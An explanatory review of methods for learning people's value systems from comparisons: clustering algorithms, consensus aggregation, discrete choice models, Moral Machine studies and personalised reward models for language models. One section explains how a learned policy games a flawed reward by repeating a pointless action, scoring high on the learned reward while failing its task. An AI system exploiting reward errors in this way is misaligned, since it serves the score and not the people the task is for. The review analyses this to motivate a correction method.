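### Learning what each group would do

For decisions that unfold step by step, a software agent acting for a cluster needs a policy as well as a ranking. The 2026 algorithm learns one for each cluster, using a single network that takes the weights as an input, so that entering a cluster's weights produces that cluster's policy. It works as follows:

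1. Run a version of the 2025 algorithm on a fixed set of trajectory comparisons until representativeness, and coherence on every value, reach 0.85.
2. Let a software agent act in the environment with the current policy for one of the clusters, plus some random actions, and store what it does.
3. At regular intervals, show some of the people pairs of these trajectories and ask which is better on each value and which they prefer overall.
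4. Use the answers to reassign people and refit the weights and the grounding.
5. Improve the policies with the updated rewards, and return to step 2.

The people in the experiments are simulated, and they answer a great many questions. In the Firefighters environment, the published settings give 400 rounds in which 11 people each judge 300 pairs. That is about 1.3 million judgements, or 88,000 for each member of a society of 15, and each judgement needs three answers. The authors describe their feedback as less demanding than that of an existing method because each person answers only for their own priorities, not for arbitrary weights. But they say that real applications would need fewer questions.

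### Results with simulated societies

The Firefighters society had 15 agents, three for each of five sets of weights on professionalism and proximity. In the other environment, Multivalued Car, a car crosses a grid of roads. The three values there are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The Multivalued Car society had 28 agents, two for each of 14 sets of weights. The agents in each society shared one true grounding, so a perfect learner would have reached a coherence of 1.

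The authors chose the sets of weights so that the best policies for those weights covered the *Pareto front*, the policies that cannot improve on one value without losing on another. They kept half of each agent's comparisons for testing and ran every method ten times. In the table, "Static data" means that the algorithm ran without asking further questions, and ordinary reinforcement learning was then applied to the rewards it had learned. The authors compared their algorithm with a preference-based method by Mu, Luan and Jia, which learns from comparisons made under many different weights. That method does not form clusters, so they gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the set that fit best.

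| Environment | Method | Clusters found | Representativeness | Coherence on each value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Static data | 2 | 0.915 | professionalism 0.860, proximity 0.858 | 46.7 |
| | Rival | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | professionalism 0.863, proximity 0.920 | 1.2 |
| | New algorithm | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | professionalism 0.967, proximity 0.951 | 0.2 |
| Multivalued Car | Static data | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | achievement 0.775, safety 0.682, comfort 0.628 | 18.6 |
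| | Rival | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | achievement 0.884, safety 0.750, comfort 0.649 | 1.8 |
| | New algorithm | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | achievement 0.886, safety 0.883, comfort 0.748 | 1.5 |

The last column shows the largest shortfall of the clusters' policies across all sets of weights. For each set of weights, the shortfall is how far the best weighted total that these policies achieve falls below the total of a reference policy on the Pareto front.

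In Multivalued Car, the new algorithm predicts overall preferences better than the rival by only 0.018, which is small given that each method's results varied by 0.013 between runs. Its advantage is larger in learning what the values mean, especially safety. But it gets about a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong, even though all 28 agents agree perfectly about what comfort is. A cluster's weight on comfort therefore applies to a score that often differs from the agents' own judgements. Overall predictions can still be accurate, because errors on comfort matter little when the other values decide the comparison.

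The policies were good but usually not optimal. In Firefighters, 47 per cent of the new algorithm's clusters had a policy exactly on the Pareto front, compared with 41 per cent for the baseline algorithm. Sometimes two clusters with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

### Accurate predictions and incompetent policies

The static-data method reproduced 91.5 per cent of overall preferences in Firefighters, almost as many as the rival method. Yet Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call its policies "incompetent". None of them scored above zero on both values in any of the ten runs. The best policies earn totals between about 5 and 7, so a loss of 46.7 means a total of roughly −40 in an episode of at most 50 steps. Since the worst actions score −1 per step, an agent reaches −40 only by spending nearly the whole episode on actions that are pointless or leave the firefighter incapacitated.

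Both results can be true because they come from testing the learned rewards on different behaviour. The test comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, in which 80 per cent of the trajectories followed the agents' own near-optimal policies and the rest were random. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches every possible trajectory for the one with the highest learned reward. If the reward is badly wrong anywhere, the search is likely to end up there.

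Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true professionalism reward for preparing equipment that is already prepared is −1, but the learned reward is +0.2. If this happens once in a ten-step rescue, the learned total is 1.2 too high, which will seldom change how the rescue compares with a much worse trajectory. But a policy can also prepare the same equipment 50 times. Its learned total is then 10, which is more than any rescue earns, while its true total is −50. The test set contains no trajectories like this, so the error hardly affects representativeness.

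The new algorithm can correct the mistake because it collects comparisons of the trajectories that its own policies produce. When a policy repeatedly prepares the same equipment, the simulated people compare the result with a proper rescue and prefer the rescue. The reward for the pointless action then falls, and the policy has to change. For a system that acts on people's behalf, these comparisons matter most, but a fixed dataset of sensible behaviour does not contain them.

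Rewards learned from a fixed dataset can still produce good policies, as they did in the group's earlier Firefighters experiment. That experiment used 10,000 comparisons with exact numerical labels, and its data included much more bad behaviour. The static-data method had 1,500 comparisons per value, which recorded only which trajectory was better. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

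### Merging everyone into one value system

An older approach reduces the individual value systems to a single consensus. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system with the smallest total distance from everybody's own. If person i holds a position rᵢ, such as a weight on safety, the consensus c minimises

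(Σᵢ |rᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where p controls how much large disagreements count. Take five people whose weights on safety are 0.2, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9. With p = 1, the consensus is the middle position, 0.25, and it would stay there if the fifth person moved from 0.9 to 0.4. With p = 2, it is the average, 0.37. As p grows without limit, only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus moves to 0.55, halfway between the two extremes and far from all five people.

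Lera-Leri and colleagues call the case p = 1 utilitarian, because it serves the majority, and the other extreme egalitarian, because it does as much as possible for the person who is worst off. They leave the choice of p to the decision-maker. The method merges people's weights and also their judgements about how far each option promotes each value, so it does not start from a shared grounding. Lera-Leri and colleagues applied it to a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, in which residents divided 100 points among six policy options, and to European countries' answers in the European Values Study.

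"Utilitarian" can also refer to a different calculation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each person's weight vector to the same length, then averages the vectors. When each person's total for an option is a weighted sum, the average of those totals equals the option's total under the average weights, so choosing by the average weights maximises average satisfaction.

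Averaging the weights can still leave a minority with no influence on the group's choice. Suppose eight of ten drivers care only about efficiency, two care only about sustainability, and all ten must take the same route. The average weights are (0.8, 0.2), which give the city route a score of −1.4, the ring road −1.8 and the back road −3.2. The group takes the city route, which is the worst of the three for sustainability and the one the other eight drivers would choose on their own.

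In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), participants strongly preferred compromises chosen by multiplying the satisfaction of different groups, a rule known as the Nash product, to those chosen by adding it. If one plan gives two groups satisfaction of 9 and 1 and another gives them 5 and 4, the first has the higher sum (10 against 9), but the second has the higher product (20 against 9).

### Several agreements

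Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object that a single consensus may represent nobody and that people cannot refuse it. In their method, each person states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. Each person's software agent repeatedly adjusts their value system towards those of similar people, while also pulling it back towards the one they stated. Two people stay connected only while the agreement remains within both their limits. This produces several groups, each with its own grounding and weights.

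The method penalizes concessions more heavily on the values a person cares about. If somebody gives safety a weight of 0.6, moving a safety score by one point carries a penalty of 6.25, compared with about 2 at a weight of 0.3. In tests on the Dutch consultation and European survey data, the resulting agreements were substantially closer to people's own value systems than a single consensus was. Splitting people into more groups makes this easier to achieve, and a separate agreement for each person would score best on this measure.

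Clusters suit decisions that can differ between people, such as each driver's route. If a town can build only one road, it still has to choose between the clusters, and the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has no rule for doing so. A consensus method provides one, but final weights of (0.5, 0.5) could describe either a town of moderates or a town split into two opposed halves.

### How minorities disappear

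A cluster model can also have high representativeness while fitting a minority poorly, because representativeness is an average. If a model reproduces 95 per cent of the comparisons of 95 people but only half of those of the other five, its representativeness is still 0.93. Giving those five a value system that reproduces 95 per cent of their comparisons would add only 0.02. The 2026 algorithm also merges clusters when all their weights differ by less than 0.05, and gives everyone in them the larger cluster's value system. Reporting how well the model fits the worst-served people, alongside the average, would reveal the problem.

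Disagreement about meaning is harder to detect. Suppose Dan cares only about sustainability and, based on his own understanding of it, ranks the ring road first, the back road second and the city route last. Under the shared grounding, this ranking requires a weight of between 1/3 and 1/2 on efficiency, a value he does not care about. The model would wrongly represent his different understanding of sustainability as a difference in priorities.

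In an example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and rate both from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend gives the private car 7 on every value and car sharing 1, while another does the reverse. No set of weights would change either friend's preference, so their dispute is entirely about what the values mean. A model with one grounding and several sets of weights would have to treat at least one of them as mistaken on every value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a shared grounding may not exist in multicultural societies, and propose future work on learning separate groundings for different people.

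## How well does the model fit real people's choices?

Most of the Madrid group's experiments use simulated agents, including the societies in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' later paper with Vamplew. Only the group's 2025 paper applies the model to real people, using a survey of train passengers in Switzerland.

### The train survey

The survey comes from Vrtic and Axhausen's work on tilting trains, published in 2003. R Documentation's *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData* describes it as a stated choice survey, so the passengers chose between hypothetical journeys. Each of the 388 passengers answered nine questions, for a total of 3,492 choices. Every question offered two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of interchanges and headway (the time between trains). The survey also recorded each passenger's income, whether they had a car, and whether the trip was for commuting, shopping,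 business or leisure.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices. Time efficiency ranks routes by travel time, and cost efficiency ranks them by price. For comfort, a route counts as better if it has both fewer interchanges and a shorter headway. In 28 per cent of the questions, one route had fewer interchanges and the other had the shorter headway. The definition doesn't rank such pairs, so the learner can give the two routes any comfort scores.

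The researchers generated the value-by-value comparisons from their own definitions, as if all 388 passengers agreed with them. The passengers were not asked which routes they found comfortable. A coherence of 1 in this study therefore means that the networks learned the researchers' definitions. It is not evidence for the model's assumption that passengers share a grounding.

### What the named values cost

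The table shows how many of the passengers' choices each version of the model reproduced. Guessing would reproduce half of them.

| How the model learned the scores | Sets of weights | Choices reproduced | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the definitions first, with weights fitted afterwards | 1 | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Together with the weights | 1 | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Together with the weights | 3 | 84.5% | 1, 1, 1 |
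| Together, with only a weak penalty for breaking the definitions | 1 | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Together, with only a weak penalty for breaking the definitions | 3 | 86.4% | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
| From the choices alone, with no named values | 1 | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower on each |

The model correctly predicts about 7.3 of each passenger's nine choices when it uses one set of weights for everybody. Using three sets raises this to 7.6, and dropping the named values raises it to 8.7.

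The version without named values has the same network design as the others, but its scores do not have to represent time, cost and comfort. A weighted sum of unrestricted scores can represent any ranking of the routes, because one of the scores can simply be that ranking. The drop from 96.4 to 80.7 per cent therefore comes from requiring the scores to fit the definitions, not from adding them up.

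Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the passengers' preferences are too complex for linear weights on easily understood values. They may be right. For instance, passengers might pay more to save ten minutes on a long journey than on a short one, which a model that scores time and cost separately can't easily represent. But a weakness in the comparison probably exaggerates how much worse the linear model fits.

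### No held-out choices

Neither the paper nor its supplement describes setting any choices aside for testing. The percentages therefore seem to measure how well each model reproduces the choices it was trained on, which a flexible model can do partly by memorising them. Based on the layers the paper lists, the three networks have about 2,700 adjustable parameters in total, compared with 3,492 choices. Each passenger also compared different pairs of journeys, so the network rarely had to fit conflicting answers to the same question.

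The definitions limit how much a model can memorise, so the version without named values would probably lose more accuracy than the others on new choices. The gap of almost 16 percentage points would then shrink, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

The gain from having three value systems has a similar problem, because the algorithm assigns each passenger to whichever system best fits their nine choices. Picking the best of three improves the fit even when the choices are random. If passengers had tossed a coin for every answer, three unrelated value systems would each match 50 per cent of the answers on average, but the best of the three for each passenger would match about 64 per cent. A fairer test would assign each passenger using eight choices and predict the ninth.

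However, the search may have missed better solutions with three clusters, because each candidate with several clusters received about 1,000 rounds of adjustment, while the single value system received 5,000. With the weak penalty, three sets of weights did worse than one, even though all three could in principle have been identical to the single set.

### Why comfort took nearly all the weight

The single value system has weights of about 0 on time, 0 on cost and 0.99 on comfort. Taken literally, these weights would mean that Swiss passengers do not care how long a journey takes or what it costs.

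Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the learner exploited the 28 per cent of questions in which comfort was undefined. Suppose one route is direct but runs hourly, while the other has a change but runs every half hour and is 20 minutes faster. If most passengers take the faster route, the learner can raise that route's comfort score without breaking the definition of comfort. The comfort network receives all four attributes as inputs, so it can learn to do this whenever a route is fast or cheap. The learner can't adjust the time and cost scores in the same way, because the definitions fix how routes rank on both. The comfort score would then reflect whatever else explains the choices.

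The sequential version supports this reading. In that version, the learner fixed the comfort scores before using any choice data, so it could not adjust them to fit the choices. Some of the 5.7 points gained by learning the scores and weights together may therefore come from comfort scores that also reflect time and money.

With nearly all the weight on comfort, the model predicts that passengers will choose the more comfortable route in the 72 per cent of questions where the definition identifies one. Even if it got every other question right, it would need to be right in about 73 per cent of these to reach 80.7 per cent overall. So if the tiny weights left on time and cost had no effect on the predictions, passengers usually did prefer the route that was more comfortable in the ordinary sense, with fewer changes and more frequent trains.

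### Business travellers and shoppers

Two clusters scored best on the researchers' formula for balancing fit against distinctness, but they reproduced only 81.5 per cent of the choices, barely more than a single value system did, so the researchers preferred three. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last three columns show facts that the learner was not given.

| Weights (time, cost, comfort) | People | Choices reproduced | Average income (dollars) | On business | Shopping |
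|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% | 75,090 | 6% | 9% |
| (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% | 84,128 | 23% | 3% |
| (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% | 69,294 | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | 84.5% | 76,508 | 9% | 8% |

Business travellers are about two and a half times as common in the time cluster as in the whole sample, and shoppers are about twice as common in the cost cluster. Members of the cost cluster tend to earn less and are less likely to have a car. These patterns make sense. They are better evidence for the clusters than the fit is, because the learner did not use trip purpose, income or car ownership.

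The head counts support the business-travel pattern more strongly than the shopping pattern. About 20 of the 37 business travellers were in the time cluster, compared with about 8 expected if trip purpose made no difference, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. About 6 of the 32 shoppers were in the cost cluster, compared with an expected 3. The paper reports that both patterns recurred in all ten runs, but every run used the same passengers, so this doesn't show whether the three extra shoppers would appear in another sample.

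Most people in the time cluster were not on business either, and about half were travelling for leisure. A business traveller may choose the fast train because an employer pays for it, and so might belong to another cluster at the weekend. The authors propose separating the purpose of a trip from the traveller's values in future work.

### How transport economists estimate weights

Transport economists have been estimating weights like these for decades. Their standard tool, the *discrete choice model*, gives every option a utility, usually a weighted sum of its attributes, and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. For the train survey, a simple version with invented coefficients would be

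U = −0.06 × minutes − 0.12 × francs − 0.02 × headway − 0.9 × interchanges

The ratio of two coefficients shows how much of one thing passengers would trade for another. Here a minute is worth 0.06 ÷ 0.12 = 0.5 francs, or 30 francs an hour, and an interchange is as bad as 15 extra minutes. A railway can use these figures to decide whether a faster connection is worth the money, and passengers can say whether the figures sound right.

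The weights in the Madrid model don't show which value matters most within a cluster, because comparisons that record only which route is better don't determine the scale of each value's scores. If the network's time scores were all ten times as large, the time cluster's weights of (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) would have to become about (0.19, 0.11, 0.70) to produce the same choices, and it would look like a comfort cluster. Comparing weights between clusters is safer, because all clusters share one grounding. The second cluster gives more weight to time than the others do on any scale.

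Economists also have their own versions of clustering, such as the *latent-class model*, which assumes that the population contains a few classes with different coefficients and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each class. The Swiss survey comes with Apollo, a program for estimating choice models, so such models already exist for the same people. Apollo's *LC no covariates output* (2025) records a latent-class model of all 3,492 choices, and its *EM LC no covariates output* (2025) records another that starts with expectation-maximisation, the method that the Madrid group's clustering builds on. In both outputs, the fit gets worse in every direction from the estimated coefficients. This bears on identifiability because it rules out a neighbouring set of coefficients that explains the choices equally well.

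A *mixed logit* replaces the classes with coefficients that vary continuously from person to person. In Apollo's *MMNL preference space output*, the coefficients follow lognormal distributions, which never produce negative numbers and so rule out negative weights, as the Madrid group did. The output lists the 20 passengers whom the model predicts worst. The average probability it gave to their actual choices ranged from 0.26 to 0.41, below the 0.5 of a coin toss. The model therefore predicted about one passenger in twenty poorly, even though it allows for a wide range of tastes.

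*Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) gives better evidence than the Swiss study of how much accuracy a simple model loses. It tested hundreds of methods on travel choices and found that discrete choice models can come within 3 to 4 percentage points of the most accurate machine learning methods. Accuracy varied a lot between settings, but the ranking of the methods was very stable. The paper still recommends neural networks, random forests and combinations of models as the baseline for prediction, partly because discrete choice models take much longer to compute on large datasets.

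The benchmark suggests that summing a few attributes loses little in predicting travel, although it does not test named values and its models can put a separate coefficient on each attribute. The Madrid group's larger loss may have more to do with how the three values were defined and with memorisation than with summing. Researchers who want more flexibility have moved away from fixed weights. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) notes that classical methods generally use linear utilities and broad characteristics of whole routes, and proposes rewards that change with the context of the trip.

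### Weights on lives

The largest tests of weighted sums on moral choices use the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Visitors decide whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or against a red light.

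*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) models these decisions in two layers that resemble a grounding and a value system. A fixed table translates the characters into 18 abstract features, such as "old", "female" or "doctor", and each person has a weight for every feature. Unlike value weights, these may be negative. The model treats each person's weights as a variation on the average of a group, so it can estimate them from fewer answers when it also has data from other members of the group.

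The researchers drew on 10,000 visitors who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people and predicted the remaining five. They then compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everyone, on the characters themselves
- one set of weights for everyone, on the abstract features
- separate weights for each person, with no group to learn from

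Kim and colleagues show the accuracy rates in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text. They report that their model kept improving as they added people, while the model that treats each person in isolation did not, because it doesn't use other people's answers. They attribute separate gains to the abstract features, the individual weights and the group structure. A route planner with eight recorded choices per user could use their approach instead of sorting users into clusters. Each user would have their own weights, and data from the group would help estimate those that the user's choices don't settle.

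The group also looked at how long people took to answer. Across 22,451 judgements, 1,727 Americans answered more slowly when the model gave the two options similar totals. This is a useful check because predicting a choice only tests which total is higher, while response times also give some evidence about the size of the difference.

### A weighted sum against a neural network

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians, enough data to measure what a weighted sum misses. They trained several models on 80 per cent of the decisions and tested them on the rest. One model added up the worth of the characters on each side. Another used two rules, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for people who cross illegally. A third combined the characters' worth and both penalties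 in one sum with 22 parameters. They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters.

| Model | Test decisions predicted |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and rules in one sum | 75.6% |
| The same sum with added features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is the ceiling for a model without information about who is answering. People disagree about the same dilemma, so such a model can do no better than predict the majority choice. Agrawal and colleagues computed the ceiling from the same decisions they tested it on, so it is slightly too high.

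On held-out choices, the combined sum trailed the network by only 1.2 points, compared with 16 points in the train study. The 22-parameter sum also beat the network on small samples, but the network overtook it as the data grew.

A small average gap can hide large errors, though. In one dilemma with 2,541 answers, the car could stay on course and kill a human who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The sum predicted that 70 per cent would let the human die, but only 30 per cent did. In the sum, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in worth between a human and an animal. Most respondents evidently put a human before an animal whatever the other circumstances.

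Agrawal and colleagues found such cases by looking for the largest disagreements between the sum and the neural network. Comparing the sum directly with the raw data had turned up flukes, such as a dilemma in which 99 per cent of respondents apparently preferred killing four humans to killing a dog and three cats. They then added a feature to the sum for each group of errors, starting with a bonus for humans in any choice between humans and animals. Later features applied only to combinations of circumstances, and after four rounds the sum matched the network. The result was still a weighted sum with readable terms, but it was less simple than the original.

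Agrawal and colleagues also tested additivity directly. If values are additive, adding the same adult to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman raises both totals equally and should not change the choice. In a preregistered experiment, the added adult usually made no difference when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child was crossing illegally, it made people less willing to save the child's side in three of the four comparisons. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for ignoring a red light but hold an adult responsible. A model with one fixed penalty for illegal crossing cannot represent this difference.

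### Fitting one person at a time

A weighted sum could fit the Moral Machine's population-level figures well without describing how any individual decides. Research on who should receive a donated kidney fits models to individuals. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses pairs of hypothetical patients who differ in their number of dependents, the years of life they would gain, their years on the waiting list and their criminal record. It compares models built from the kinds of rules people say they use with decision trees and with logistic models, which are weighted sums. The paper reports high accuracy for the rule-based models and argues that they give more insight into how each person decides.

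Good predictions do not show which kind of model correctly describes how a person decides. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) points out that the model that best fits a person's answers may not be the one they used, and that two different models can make the same predictions. To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a person who gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents and breaks ties by less history of alcohol use, then less criminal history, then more life to gain. They then checked how closely models fitted to different samples of this person's choices agreed. Some disagreement between models fitted to a real participant's two sessions may therefore come from the fitting rather than from a change of mind.

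### Altruism in a cooking game

These studies all ask people to pick one of two options. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead learns rewards from people's behaviour over time. In the study, 300 Americans played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a player has 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook, controlled by the computer, had to walk further to fetch onions. The player could help by leaving an onion on a shared counter, but this left less time for their own soups.

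The 110 participants who identified as Latino gave away 0.24 onions per soup they delivered in the first round, and the 190 who identified as White gave away 0.14. The researchers trained a separate reward function for each group with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using 2,958 short sequences that began with picking up an onion. The reward came from a small neural network with 18 inputs rather than a weighted sum, but the researchers still measured the value it assigned to particular features. On a scale where onions in the player's own pot are worth 1, the other cook having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

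The learned rewards correctly ranked the two groups by how much they shared, including in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Oliveira and colleagues compared whole sequences of play in training and did not report how often the rewards predict an individual's next decision. Those predictions might well be poor, because sharing varies widely within each group. The groups differ by 0.10 onions per soup, while the standard deviation within each is more than 0.20, so many White participants shared more than the typical Latino participant.

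The game also shows how quickly such behaviour can change. In the second round, participants had the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them met a computer player who gave them onions. After a minute of this help, those participants shared much more in the third round than they had in the first, while the others behaved about as before. The researchers trained their rewards only on the first round. Rewards trained on the third would presumably have made the participants who received help look more altruistic.

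In a last test, the researchers applied the learned numbers to a new problem, in which an agent with a regular income can keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. Here the reward was a weighted sum, apart from a penalty for running out of money. It gave a weight of 1 to the agent itself having money and, depending on the group, 0.27 or 0.08 to the other agent having money. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often. The researchers matched onions to money by hand, and no people played the donation game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would differ in the same way with money.

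## How do language models use weighted sums of rewards?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn from people's comparisons. A developer shows people a *prompt*, such as a user's question, with two responses and asks which is better. The developer uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Developers train most reward models by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on everybody's comparisons at once, so each reward model learns one reward function for all users.

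In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a chatbot disappoints people when it ignores their individual preferences. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one response and 49 per cent prefer another. A chatbot that always gives the more popular response disappoints the same 49 per cent every time. If it varies its responses in proportion to their popularity, it disappoints everybody about half the time.

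Several methods replace the single score with a weighted sum. In some, the designer names the components in advance, for example "helpfulness" and "truthfulness". In others, the components are *latent*, meaning an algorithm learns them from many users' choices and nobody has said what they stand for.

### ArmoRM: components with names

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built an early reward model with named components, called ArmoRM. They worked from ratings, which keep the sizes of differences that simple comparisons lose. Their method has five steps:

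1. Collect ratings of responses on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and the readability of computer code, from eight public datasets. Rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1.
2. Feed each prompt and response into an existing reward model and record the list of numbers in its last internal layer.
3. For each objective, fit a linear formula that predicts the ratings from those numbers. This gives 19 scores, r₁ to r₁₉.
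4. Correct the scores for length, since raters tend to give long responses higher marks on most objectives. The corrected score is rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity, with λᵢ chosen so that rᵢ′ no longer correlates with verbosity.
5. Train a small *gating network* that reads only the prompt x and puts out 19 non-negative weights, g₁(x) to g₁₉(x), which sum to 1. This step uses ordinary comparisons and leaves the scores fixed.

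The reward for response y is then

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁′(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′(x, y)

The weights depend on the prompt because safety matters more in some conversations than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a question about mixing chemicals, the gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.7, so the safer response scores higher overall, 0.81 to 0.55. For a maths problem, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, so the more helpful response scores higher, 0.85 to 0.63.

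The length correction can give verbosity a negative weight. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a weight of 0.6 on corrected helpfulness also puts a weight of −0.3 on verbosity. The Madrid group's model rules out negative weights, but a penalty on length seems reasonable because length is hardly a value.

The table compares ArmoRM with the single-score Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The figures are the percentages of response pairs each model ranked correctly in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

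| Part of the test | Single score | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older datasets (counted half) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Unlike in the Swiss train study, naming the components did not reduce overall accuracy here. One reason may be that ArmoRM has 19 components instead of three, and weights that change with every prompt. Wang and colleagues do not report results for fixed weights, so it is unclear from the table how much the changing weights contribute. Some of the gain is also possible without components, since a model of the same size that reads both responses together and compares them scored 85.7.

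ArmoRM's components are grounded in much the same way as the Madrid group's values, because each has a name and is trained only on judgements of the quality it names. But the same name can cover ratings from different judges. Helpfulness appears twice among the 19 objectives, once rated by 200 people in the United States and once by the language model GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues kept the two apart because the judges followed different instructions. At least two other objectives are grades for overall quality. We can't infer priorities from a large weight on one of these, because the rater has already weighed everything to reach the grade.

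Nor do ArmoRM's weights describe anybody's value system. Two users who type the same prompt get the same weights, however much their priorities differ.

### LoRe: components found in people's choices

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user separate weights on latent components. User u's reward for a response is

Rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵤ_B R_B(x, y)

where the B weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This is the formula for a value system, with unnamed components in place of the alignment functions. The method works as follows:

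1. Take an existing reward model and use it to turn each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Set up a table of B × 4,096 adjustable numbers that converts this list into B component scores.
3. Give every user in the training data a set of B weights.
4. Adjust the table and all the weights together to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on each user's own choices.
5. When a new user arrives, freeze the table and fit only that user's weights to a few answers.

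The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. Bose and colleagues tested values of B between 2 and 50 and chose the one that worked best on held-out data. The method lets every user have a different mixture, unlike the Madrid group's model of a society, which uses clusters.

The table shows how often the method predicted new users' choices on pairs it had not trained on. The single reward model used the same 4,096 numbers.

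| Data | New users | Answers from each | Single reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000, simulated | 9 | 86.4% to 93.1% | 93.3% to 96.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM results are the least informative about people. The dataset's simulated users score responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so they fit the method's assumptions exactly. Each test pair also consists of a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, which makes the choices easy to predict. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) still test their methods on this dataset. In the second paper, a single reward model was already right 92.4 per cent of the time for five simulated users.

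The gains over a single reward model vary in data from real people. On the Reddit summaries, the advantage was 6.2 points when each training user supplied 100 answers but 2.4 points when each supplied 150, because the single reward model improved more with the extra data. The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprising, since four answers rule out only a small part of the possible weights. Some of that gain may come from differences in how the two models were trained rather than from anything learned about the individual. Researchers could test how much by predicting each person's choices with someone else's weights.

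### Choosing questions for a new user

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, with six or eight components and weights that can be negative. Its system also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it works out which sets of weights are still plausible and looks for two responses whose predicted ranking varies most across those sets. A route planner may have no real journey that offers the trade-off it needs to ask about, but a language model can write responses that do. The system was as accurate after 15 chosen questions as it was after more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed over 500 to reach the same accuracy.

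The researchers tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer answered 15 questions and then chose 15 times between a standard response from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version revised to suit their estimated weights. Volunteers chose the revised version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77 per cent. Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent. The study didn't include responses revised for the average user or for a different volunteer, so it doesn't show how much of the preference was due to the personal weights.

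Most of the group's other results come from language models simulating users. In tests on profiles of PRISM participants, responses chosen with weights based on five answers beat the standard response 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for responses that followed the participants' own written instructions to the chatbot. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a written user profile helped some reward models but not others, depending on the underlying language model.

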